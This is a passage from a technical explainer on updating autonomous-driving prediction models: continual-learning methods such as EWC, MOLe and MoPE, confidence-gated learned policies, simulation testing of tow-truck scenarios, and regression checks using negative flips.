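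EWC stores two numbers for each parameter, its old value and its importance, so developers don't need to keep recordings. They do have to calculate the importance before they delete the data. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a form of gradient projection that stores a compact set of gradient directions instead of examples, which saves memory and improves privacy. Other researchers train a second model to generate artificial examples of old contexts. The forecaster will forget rare cases if that model produces too few of them, and the privacy problem remains if the model has memorised real journeys.

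These methods let developers train without the old recordings, but developers still need examples from the old conditions to check what the updated model has forgotten. If a company deletes every recording of a roundabout, it can't measure whether forecasts there have become worse without recording the roundabout again, under rules that let it keep the data at least until the test is over.

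## Adding a separate model for a new context, and learning during operation

With replay, penalties or fine-tuning, developers change the deployed model's parameters and try to limit how much it forgets. They can instead leave that model unchanged, train a second one for the new context, and add a rule that chooses between them. The old model can't forget how cars move through a roundabout, because its parameters stay the same. But forecasts at roundabouts can still get worse if the rule picks the wrong model there.

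If a machine alternates between environments, the reliability of a single classifier that keeps adapting would fluctuate as the machine moved back and forth. Ghobrial and colleagues therefore propose a separate adapted classifier for each environment, tagged with where it should be used. This is enough if the machine can look up its environment on a map, but a car that drives onto ice has to detect for itself that the road has changed.

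### Inferring the context from prediction errors

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) introduces MOLe, a method that infers the context from how well each of its models predicts recent events. Each model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and motor commands. A planner uses the model to simulate 1,000 random sequences of ten commands, executes the first command of the sequence with the best predicted result, and then plans again. The robot observes the true next state a moment later, so nobody has to label the data.

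The method starts with one model and repeats these steps as the robot moves:

1. It gives each known context a prior probability, according to how often the context has occurred, and reserves a little for a context it has never met.
2. It computes the likelihood of the last 16 state changes under each existing model and under a fresh one. The fresh model first adapts to a separate set of nearby data, so that its score doesn't come from the data it has just learned.
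3. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. If the new context comes out more probable than every existing one, the fresh model joins the collection.
4. Every model takes a training step on the latest data, scaled by the probability of its context.
5. The planner uses the model that best explains the latest data.

The prior in the first step is a Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from a picture of customers who enter a restaurant one by one and tend to join the tables that already have the most people, but sometimes start a new table. At step $t$,

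$$P(\text{context } i)=\frac{n_i}{t-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new})=\frac{\alpha}{t-1+\alpha}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of earlier cases in context $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how readily the method opens a new one. A case can count partly towards two contexts, so $n_i$ need not be a whole number.

The new model can learn from so little data only because the researchers prepared it with meta-learning. They trained it on many different tasks to find starting parameters from which one or a few small updates improve the forecast. An ordinary network usually needs many passes over far more data.

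### A worked example

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a car has encountered 60 cases on dry roads and 39 on wet roads. It now reaches an icy road. Neither existing model predicts how the car slides, but the fresh model does fairly well.

| Context | Prior | Likelihood of recent data | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00060 | 9.4% |
| Wet | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.00078 | 12.2% |
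| New | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 | 78.4% |

The method would add the fresh model, although its prior was only 1 per cent. If the fresh model's likelihood had been below 0.078, its prior times its likelihood would have been below 0.00078, and the method would have kept to the wet-road model.

The result depends on $\alpha$ and on how much the car has driven. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new context gets 27 per cent and the wet road 41 per cent, so the method does not add a context. With $\alpha=1$ but a hundred times as many earlier cases in the same proportions, the new context gets only 3.5 per cent. A system with more earlier cases therefore needs stronger evidence to add a context.

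The window holds 16 state changes, so if the fresh model makes each one twice as likely as the wet-road model does, the likelihoods differ by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, which outweighs most priors. But multiplying the likelihoods treats the 16 errors as independent. A gust of wind or a bump can disturb several steps in a row, and the method then counts one disturbance as several pieces of evidence.

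The example also shows that MOLe keeps updating the old models. With probabilities like these, the dry-road model would take a step about a tenth of the usual size towards predicting ice. One such step is harmless, but many of them over a long stretch of ambiguous road could make the model less accurate on dry roads.

### Results on simulated robots

The researchers tested MOLe on a simulated two-legged runner and six-legged crawler. They compared it with a single model that kept updating, a model that adapted at every step and then discarded the change, and two models without the meta-learned starting point, one fixed and one updated during operation.

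The runner was first trained on gentle slopes and tested on steep hills and basins. Both models without meta-learning did badly. MOLe did well with a single context, so uphill and downhill, which a person would probably have listed separately, didn't need separate models.

MOLe opened separate contexts for motor faults. In training, one motor at a time responded wrongly to its commands, and in some tests all of them did. The single updating model coped well as long as the fault stayed the same, but when conditions alternated, it adapted to the latest one and lost its earlier skills. MOLe instead went back to its earlier contexts, for example in a trial where the condition changed every 500 steps.

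The result was similar for the crawler when some of its legs stopped working and then recovered. With the single updating model, the crawler walked worse the second and third times its legs were normal, while with MOLe it improved with each return to normal. In a trial that also included turns, the single model's performance was within 10 per cent of MOLe's during the first 500 steps of normal forward walking, but 200 per cent lower in the last 500, which implies a negative score.

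This is good evidence that separate models prevent forgetting when a machine switches between clearly different conditions. It is weaker evidence for vehicles, because a disabled leg changes the robot's motion immediately and obviously, the test conditions were related to those in training, and a simulated robot can fall over without doing any harm.

### Networks that grow a branch for each context

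Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation for Autonomous Driving with the Mixture of Progressive Experts Network*, do freeze the old parameters. Their network, MoPE, outputs steering, acceleration and braking instead of forecasts, but a predictive model could have the same structure. For each new task, the researchers add a branch, which they call an expert, and train it while the earlier branches stay fixed. In every layer except the last, the branch for task $t$ computes

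$$z_t=\max\Big(0,\;A_t\,x+\sum_{i<t}B_i\,z_i\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $A_t\,x$ is the branch's own processing of it. Each $z_i$ is the output of the same layer in an earlier branch, and $B_i$ sets how much of it to use. The maximum replaces negative values with zero. A new branch for roundabouts can therefore reuse what the intersection branch has learned about gaps in traffic without altering that branch. A gating network gives each branch a weight, and the car follows the weighted sum of the branches' commands. The researchers also mix some old data into each round of training.

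They trained MoPE and three other methods in a driving simulator, first on intersections, then on sharp circular curves, then on roundabouts with several lanes. The success rates were:

| Method | How it protects old skills | Intersection | Circular curve | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Replays old data | 89.56% | 99.01% | 79.43% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important parameters | 95.56% | 93.04% | 15.49% |
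| OWL | Gives each task a separate output head | 96.84% | 98.7% | 55.49% |
| MoPE | Adds branches that can reuse old ones | 96.44% | 99.43% | 84.17% |

EWC retained its performance at intersections but hardly learned the roundabout, which fits the concern that its penalties increasingly restrict learning. OWL retained intersection performance best but scored 29 points lower than MoPE on the roundabout. This suggests that reusing what was learned in old contexts helps in a new one, but MoPE also differs from OWL in its gate and replay, so the connections between branches may not explain the whole gap.

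In a second experiment with mixed urban traffic, the researchers added experts to deal with earlier failures. MoPE's success rate was 84 per cent after the second round and 87 per cent after the third, while a version without the gate stopped improving in the later rounds. But the first expert kept nearly all of the weight. The second had about 2 per cent and the third about 0.2 per cent, which the researchers interpreted as specialists that act only in rare and dangerous scenes. The reported weights don't show whether the third expert took full control in one scene out of 500, which would make this interpretation right, or had 0.2 per cent of the weight in every scene, which would barely affect the steering.

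### Acting only when confidently better than a baseline

Some vehicles already have a rule-based driving policy that works fairly well, and developers want to add a learned one without making the car drive worse. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let the learned policy intervene only when the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned one is high. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, claim that with their method more training always improves or maintains performance, and that the car matches or outperforms its default policy at every stage. They tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. According to coverage republished by Tsinghua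 University, large-scale verification on open roads was still to come.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a gate of this kind in detail. They train ten networks on different random selections of the data. Each network estimates the value of an action, meaning the expected reward if the car takes that action now and follows the baseline afterwards. The learned policy acts only if three conditions hold:

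- The average estimated value of its action is at least as high as that of the baseline's action.
- The share of networks that rate its action higher exceeds a threshold.
- Training has covered both actions in similar situations often enough.

Otherwise the baseline drives. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, seven votes out of ten would not be enough.

Mathematically, the combined policy can't do worse than the baseline overall if the car departs from the baseline only where doing so has a higher value, and the values are correct. But the value estimates may be wrong even when all ten networks agree, as in any ensemble trained on one pool of data. The third condition matters because disagreement between the networks hardly separated a rare situation from an unknown one. The variance between them was 0.013 in one example with 38 training updates and 0.017 in another with none.

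The researchers tested the gate on an unprotected left turn in the CARLA driving simulator, with 1,000 attempts for each measurement. During training, the success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent. Without the gate, the learned policy did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 steps, so the gate protected the car during a long period when the learned policy alone would have been dangerous.

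However, "better than the baseline" here means only that the car completes the turn more often, because Zhou and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck. If 100 cars got stuck under the baseline, a gate with these rewards would accept a new policy under which 60 of them completed the turn and 40 crashed. Developers would have to penalise collisions far more heavily before they could call the result a lower bound on safety.

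### How separate models fail

The most direct failure is selecting the wrong model. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, but the system selects a model fitted to dry roads, where the coefficient is 0.7. From $v^2/(2\mu g)$, the dry-road model predicts a stopping distance of 29 metres, but the car needs 51 metres. Both models may be accurate in their own contexts, and testing each one separately would not reveal this failure.

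A selector that relies on recent errors also reacts late. If it uses the last 16 steps and the model runs ten times a second, the window covers 1.6 seconds, or 32 metres at 20 metres per second. A large error can trigger a switch sooner, but some error still has to occur first. A forecast of the road surface from a camera or a weather service could come earlier, but it would add another component that can be wrong.

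Blending the models avoids abrupt switches, but the blended command can be unsafe even when each expert's command is safe. If one expert steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. MOLe avoids this by picking a single model at each step. MoPE adds up its experts' commands, so its safety depends on the gate not dividing the weight between incompatible ones.

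A system can also open too many contexts. If the Chinese restaurant prior alone assigned cases to contexts, 1,000 cases would produce about 7 contexts with $\alpha=1$ and about 47 with $\alpha=10$. The likelihoods change these numbers, but a drifting sensor or a run of odd scenes can still produce meaningless contexts. MOLe has no step that merges or deletes them. Each one takes memory, divides the data further and needs its own tests. A fault may also appear only during a switch between models, and ten models allow 90 possible switches from one to another.

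Finally, when models share nothing, training one doesn't improve the others. If developers train the dry-road model on e-scooters, the wet-road model still has no training on them. Lateral connections let a new branch use what older ones have learned, but the older branches are frozen and don't improve. Each branch also links to all the branches before it, so 10 branches have 45 links and 40 have 780. Developers who add a branch for every fix will probably have to retrain a single model on everything eventually.

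### A safety check inside the working system

MOLe creates and updates its models while the robot is running, so nobody can check a new model and reject a bad one before the robot uses it. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe a framework intended to make the system do this check itself. They work at the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, part of the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, and want to use the framework for software that tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and assault ships.

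Their system has several image classifiers, each with two sets of parameters. A reserved set stays mostly fixed, and an active set learns from new images. The system replaces the reserved set with the active one only when all of these conditions hold:

1. A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched off this requirement.
2. The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
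3. The current parameters fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has told the system to maximise performance.

Under the last condition, a model that still meets its standards stays in place by default, even if a slightly better one is available. This is sensible because every replacement carries some risk.

A separate network combines the classifiers' answers according to trust scores. These include how far an image lies from a classifier's training data and how much higher the classifier scores its top answer than the next one. If no classifier's trust scores are high enough, the network signals a need for retraining or a new classifier. A runtime monitor compares the scores with the system's requirements and keeps a test set to check whether a classifier has become worse at earlier tasks. The monitor can alert the users, start retraining or shut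 the system down.

The researchers tested parts of this on small images of handwritten digits, which they rotated to imitate a changing environment. A classifier trained on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees recognised every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. They then trained the full ensemble on rotations of up to 20 degrees and rotated the incoming images further over time, running each set-up three times. When the images changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When they changed slowly, retraining with fast replacement of the data kept accuracy higher and extended the range in which the system worked. The monitor raised an alarm when versions that adapted slowly or not at all fell below the required confidence.

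The researchers describe the quick change as 10 degrees per time step and the slow one as 5 to 20 degrees, which isn't obviously slower, so the boundary between the two is hard to determine. The experiment shows that adaptation can fail to keep up, but not at what speed this happens.

A larger difficulty is that the system can't measure its accuracy on live images, because they have no labels. Goodman and colleagues used the trust scores as a substitute and found that confidence and accuracy rose and fell together. But the system also trains on images it has confidently labelled itself, so its errors can enter the training data without lowering the scores. The stored test set would reveal damage to old tasks but not mistakes on the new one. A motion forecaster is easier to check because its predictions can be compared with recorded outcomes.

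The framework also includes a component that generates data the system is likely to encounter in future, and another that checks whether the system would still meet its requirements. These two components are the closest to what a safety assessor would want, but the researchers had not yet evaluated them.

### The arguments over learning on board

Learning during operation makes most sense for a model of the machine's own body. When a drone loses part of a propeller, it can't wait nine days for a new release. Its fault may also differ from any other in the fleet, so pooled data would help little. The drone can compare each prediction with what happens at the next time step, and the change to the model can be temporary. MOLe did well under these conditions.

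The case for learning on board is much weaker for forecasts of other road users. Most of what one car learns about a towed pickup would be useful to every other car, but that knowledge stays in the one car unless the operator sends it on. In Phoenix, the second Waymo hit the pickup a few minutes after the first, and even a perfect update to the first car's model alone would not have helped the second.

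Ghobrial and colleagues cite a two-stage approach in which a system passes a minimum safety assessment before deployment and then becomes more reliable through use. This assumes that later changes improve the system. To guard against changes that don't, they point to runtime checkers that monitor the system's behaviour against safety rules. Such a checker can stop a car from following too closely, whatever the car's model predicts. It is less effective against a plausible but wrong forecast, because the resulting path may break no rule until a collision is unavoidable.

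Reinforcement learning adds a further risk because the system learns by trying actions whose results are unknown. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls the lack of a safety guarantee "absolutely unacceptable" for driving, and turns to methods that limit what the system may try. A forecasting model that learns only by observing other road users doesn't have to experiment, but a change in its forecasts still changes how the car drives.

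The hardest objection to learning during operation is that updates are difficult to test in a vehicle, which can carry only a limited test set and has little time to run it. If an update introduces a failure in one of every 10,000 situations, a random set of 1,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A larger fleet also produces more model versions to track. If 444 cars each learned separately and changed their models once a day, there would be more than 3,000 versions after a week, and investigators would need to know exactly which one was in use at the time of a crash. Regulators also limit learning during operation.

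Operators can train the model off the vehicle to get some of the speed of learning during operation and still test each update before release. In a framework that Chen, Zhao and Gao tested in simulation, connected vehicles receive updated driving strategies from the cloud. The framework produced 34.04 per cent fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard reinforcement-learning method, but this compares two ways of learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of where the training takes place.

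Another compromise is to let the vehicle choose among frozen models, using a selection rule that developers have tested along with the models. The vehicle can then respond to a wet road within seconds, without new parameters. If none of the models fits, it can slow down, fall back on a cautious baseline and send the data to the developers. Switching models works only for contexts that developers have prepared for, so the first vehicle to meet a new one must still handle it with its existing models.

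## Testing the updated model on the new context in simulation

After retraining, the new model should predict the motion of towed pickups better than the deployed one. Checking this on public roads would take hundreds of close approaches to tow trucks, which would be slow and dangerous. In a simulator, developers can repeat one approach as often as they like and change a detail each time, without endangering anyone if the car crashes.

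### From one event to a family of tests

The car's logs contain the position, heading and speed of everything it detected, along with the map and the traffic lights. Engineers can load these into a simulator to rebuild the event. It makes sense to run the deployed model first, which should fail again. If it passes, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the collision, so a pass by the updated model would be little evidence that the update fixed the problem.

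They then vary the event. The table shows a possible family of tests for the Phoenix collisions, but it does not describe Waymo's actual procedure.

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Angle between the pickup's body and its direction of travel | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 degrees |
| Speed of the tow truck | 5, 10, 15 metres per second |
| Side on which the pickup sticks out | Left, right |
| Distance at which the car first detects it | 20, 40, 60, 80 metres |
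| Visibility | Clear, dusk, rain, tow truck hidden behind a van for three seconds |

Testing every combination takes $5\times3\times2\times4\times4=480$ tests. Some changes affect others. A pickup of length $L$ and width $W$, towed at an angle $\theta$, takes up a width of $L\sin\theta+W\cos\theta$. If it is 5.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, that is 2.9 metres at 10 degrees, 3.8 at 20 and 4.5 at 30. At 20 degrees, the pickup is already too wide for a typical 3.7-metre urban lane, and at 30 degrees it sticks out by about 0.8 metres. If the candidate passes at 20 degrees and fails at 30, engineers can add tests at 22, 24, 26 and 28 degrees to narrow down the angle at which it starts to fail.

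The family also needs cases in which the old forecast was right. A pickup that points to the right may be under tow or changing lanes. A candidate that expects every angled pickup to go straight would pass all 480 tests but could hit one that was changing lanes. A candidate that brakes hard for every tow truck would also avoid collisions, so engineers should record braking and delay as well as collisions.

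### Why test events must be new

Suppose developers have recordings of 40 tow trucks. If they make 480 variants of each and divide the variants at random, nearly every tow truck will appear in both the training data and the test data. They should first divide the recordings, with perhaps 30 for training and 10 for testing, and then make the variants. The Phoenix event is worth rerunning to confirm the repair, but the result isn't independent evidence if developers used that event to design the repair.

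Variants of the same event also add less evidence than an equal number of separate events would. Suppose the candidate passes all 4,800 runs generated from ten test events with 480 variants each. The runs come from only ten tow trucks. If those ten are a random sample, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the candidate would fail on fewer than 26 per cent of new tow-truck events, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. Treating the 4,800 runs as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 0.07 per cent.

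### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, developers give the model recorded inputs and compare each forecast with what happened next. A common score is the average displacement error,

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ the recorded one. The next input comes from the recording, however bad the forecast was. The test is quick, repeatable and uses real data.

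In a closed-loop test, the forecasts have consequences. The simulator repeats these steps, often ten times per simulated second:

1. The candidate forecasts how the other road users will move from their current positions.
2. The planner chooses a path for the car.
3. A model of the vehicle moves the car along that path.
4. The simulator moves the other road users.
5. The new positions become the input for the next forecast.

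A car closing in on a towed pickup at 5 metres per second won't slow down if it wrongly forecasts that the pickup will leave the lane. Once its forecasts are right, the car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it closes another $2.5+4.2=6.7$ metres before it matches the pickup's speed. It avoids the pickup if the forecasts become right when the gap is 10 metres, but hits it if they become right a second later, when the gap is 5 metres. Open-loop scores are a useful first screen, but they can favour the worse of two models because one more second of bad forecasts hardly changes the average error over a large test set.

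### How small errors compound

A car that acts on a slightly wrong forecast ends up in a slightly different place than a human driver would have. The next scene is then a little less like the training data, so the next error may be larger.

The best-known analysis of this problem concerns imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a model that chooses the wrong action in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

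$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the model has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ at each step of leaving the expert's path, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is never more than $T^2\varepsilon$. For ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, with $\varepsilon=0.001$, this sum is about 5. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1. Doubling the duration roughly quadruples the worst case.

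The bound improves if developers measure and reduce the error in the situations that the model itself reaches. It becomes

$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in those situations, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears.

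DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, collects training data by letting the model drive while an expert labels each situation with the correct action. Developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the model and repeat. In a kart-racing game, a model trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because nearly all the laps were alike and none showed how to recover from an error. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

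Researchers have more recently disagreed about how fast errors must grow. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that total error can grow in proportion to $T$ without an expert's help during training. Their result assumes that the model minimises $-\log p$ and uses the same rule at every step, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results require a precision that a model can't reach when actions are continuous, as in steering. They construct systems that damp out disturbances, yet in which the error of a smooth, deterministic model grows exponentially with $T$. Training on sufficiently varied demonstrations avoids this exponential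 growth.

Their result concerns the worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with $T$ for a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous. Theory therefore doesn't give a developer a growth rate for a particular car. It applies even less directly to a forecaster, because the planner may leave enough room that a wrong forecast does no harm. Developers have to measure the effect by running the forecaster and the planner together.

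### Recorded, rule-based and learned traffic

A closed-loop test also needs other road users, and their behaviour can determine the result. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner with recorded, rule-based and learned traffic.

Recorded traffic repeats its logged movements, which is accurate as long as the tested car follows the log too. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the simulator reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the log by turning a different way, shifting sideways or changing speed. With recorded traffic, the tested car collided with another vehicle in 83.46 per cent of them. The researchers chose scenarios that required other drivers to react, so ordinary tests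 would produce far fewer such collisions.

Testing against recorded traffic can also hide faults. *SimNet* (2021) describes a planner that kept waiting at an intersection when the simulated traffic reacted to it. The planner had apparently learned to set off when the cars around it did. In replayed recordings, those cars always set off on time, so the fault did not appear.

Rule-based traffic reacts, usually by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In its standard form, a vehicle with speed $v$ and a gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead accelerates at

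$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $a_{\max}$ is its maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the speed it would choose on an empty road and $s^*$ the gap it wants, which grows with its own speed and with how fast it is closing in. These simulated drivers are never distracted and never misjudge a gap. The nuPlan simulator, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes it, applies the rule only to vehicles. Its pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recordings because they are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

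The rule also moves each vehicle along the centre of its lane. Unless engineers wrote a special rule for it, a pickup towed at an angle would lose the angle they want to test.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with traffic controlled by a learned model. The learned model is a diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing random noise, and it moves the vehicles that interact most with the tested car. The same planner drove the tested car in both kinds of traffic.

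| Traffic | Variety of paths (higher is more varied) | Off-road rate | Collisions among other vehicles | Collisions with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.988 | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.841 | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Learned | 0.987 | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

IDM vehicles stayed on the road and rarely hit each other, but they hit the tested car more often than the others did. Peng and colleagues explain that IDM reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so at junctions it responds late and often fails to cooperate. Rule-based traffic can therefore be too orderly in some scenes and too aggressive in others. The learned traffic was closer to the recordings on every measure in the table, though Peng and colleagues designed the model behind it.

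Traffic generated by a learned model resembles the recordings because developers train the model on them and often score it by that resemblance, as in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). Zhang and colleagues object that this challenge also lets the traffic model control the tested car, so the model can steer all the vehicles clear of each other. In a real test, the car may do something the traffic model did not predict.

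Gaps in a traffic model's training data matter more in a new context. If the model has seen hardly any towed pickups, it may move a simulated one in the direction its body points. The deployed model makes the same wrong forecast, so the simulation would match the forecast and hide the fault. A candidate that had correctly learned how towed pickups move would score worse. Engineers can prevent this by making the pickup follow its recorded path and using the traffic model only for other road users. A towed pickup can't react to the car behind it anyway, although the tow truck's driver can.

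Simulation scores are hard to compare unless the traffic is the same. In *CaRL* (2025), planners trained by imitation scored between 85 and 90 out of 100 with recorded traffic but had difficulty adapting to traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The paper's planner, which learned by trial and error, scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with IDM. Collision rates from simulation, which a company may use as a release criterion, are also hard to compare unless the traffic is the same.

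### Generated scenes

Generative simulators also generate sensor data. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that Waymo adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's driving, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the weather and the scene in words. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the data a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

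A simulator that rebuilds a scene from recorded images has no images of places the original car never went, so the simulated images break down if the tested car takes a very different route. A generative model fills in the missing parts. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include an elephant, a tornado, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Videos from outside the fleet could also help with the gap in learned traffic, because some may show vehicles being towed.

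Waymo published examples but no measurements of how often the car behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that realistic images can conceal errors of cause and physics. A generated pickup could look realistic but swing behind its tow truck in a way no real pickup does. They add that the value of evidence from such a simulator depends on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system it tests and covers the conditions that system will meet. In 2025, Waymo described its Driver and simulator as sharing a foundation model. Genie 3 may make the simulator more independent, but Waymo doesn't explain how the two designs relate.

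### The gap between simulation and the road

If a simulator is easier than the road, a bad candidate passes and developers gain false confidence. If it produces failures that would not happen on the road, developers waste time on false alarms or reject a good candidate.

Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
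| **Passes in simulation** | 80 | 5 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 5 |

The simulator and track results agree in 85 scenarios, but the simulator missed five of the car's ten failures on the track. For this reason, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting all four numbers, and separating routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

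A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that 179 try to reduce it. Many of these make simulated sensor data or traffic more realistic, but that does not necessarily make test verdicts more accurate. Better images may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error can reverse the result of a test in which the car only just brakes in time. Only 61 studies used more than one of four kinds of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three used all four. The review could not determine how many studies traced an error in the simulator through to a changed verdict.

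The evidence is thinnest for predictive models, as only two of the 235 studies tested a trajectory or motion forecaster. One likely source of error is that many simulators give the forecaster exact positions and headings. On the road, the perception system might classify a pickup travelling backwards as facing forwards, which would give the candidate an input that no simulated test had contained.

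Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by adding real parts to the simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure software simulation, a physical vehicle linked to a simulation, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. Software simulation and the linked vehicle both simplified important aspects of motion and sensing. The mixed set-up made the sensor data more realistic without making the tests less safe. But the vehicle was a small model driving indoors, and according to the later review, results from such platforms may not transfer to full-size cars.

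Running more simulations reduces random variation, but every run contains the same modelling errors. Agreement between two simulators is also weak evidence that either is accurate if both rest on the same assumptions.

### Variants that nobody generated

If the candidate passes all 480 tests, it can handle those 480 versions of the event, with that planner and in that simulator. Passing at 10 and 20 degrees gives reason to expect a pass at 15, although a learned model can behave erratically between two tested points. The tests give much less reason to expect a pass at 60 degrees, and none of them involved a strap slipping and letting the pickup swing.

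Failures that require a combination of conditions are easy to miss. Cruise's 2023 collision with a bus, for example, required three conditions at once. If engineers list ten conditions that may be present or absent and switch them on one at a time, they run 11 tests, including one with every condition absent, and miss every failure that requires two or more conditions. Testing every combination takes 1,024 tests, including 45 for pairs and 120 for groups of three. Engineers can run that many in simulation, but the tests cover only the conditions they listed.

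When a road floods, a single variable such as driving speed can matter a great deal. The simulated scenes that Waymo published in February 2026 included a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled its software because, on higher-speed roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop. Waymo has not said which floods it had simulated, so the recall doesn't show that its tests missed this case. But passing a test in the cul-de-sac would have been little evidence that the car could handle a flooded fast road, where it has less time to stop.

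Random sampling gives a more general result. If the candidate passes all 300 variants drawn at random from a realistic distribution, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 1 per cent of that distribution, by the same arithmetic as in an audit of labels. But they have to estimate the distribution from recorded events, and a fleet that has just encountered its first towed pickups has recorded very few.

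## Checking that the update has not broken what worked before

A candidate that handles towed pickups in simulation may have become worse at something the deployed model did well. To find out, developers run both models on a fixed set of earlier scenarios, called a regression test set. Comparing only the overall pass rates can hide new failures. For example, if both models pass 950 of 1,000 scenarios, the candidate may still fail 40 scenarios with cyclists at junctions that the deployed model passed, while passing 40 parking manoeuvres that the deployed model failed.

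### Lost and gained cases

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for a test case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They worked on image classifiers at Amazon, but the definition fits any test with a pass mark. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses "positive flip" for the opposite case. If a candidate loses $L$ cases and gains $G$ out of $n$, then

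$$\text{change in pass rate}=\frac{G-L}{n}$$

The pass rate therefore stays the same whenever the two numbers are equal, whether both are zero or both are 40.

Negative flips occur because ordinary training reduces the model's overall error without constraining its output on any particular example. To reduce them, Yan and colleagues train the new model partly to match the old one's outputs, with more weight on the examples that the old model got right. This avoids a weakness of methods that copy all the old outputs, including the wrong ones. Their method does not eliminate negative flips, so developers still have to count them.

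### Do the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, updated a driving planner and ran the old and new versions on the same 56 simulated scenarios. One of their updates gave these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 20 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 4 | 20 |

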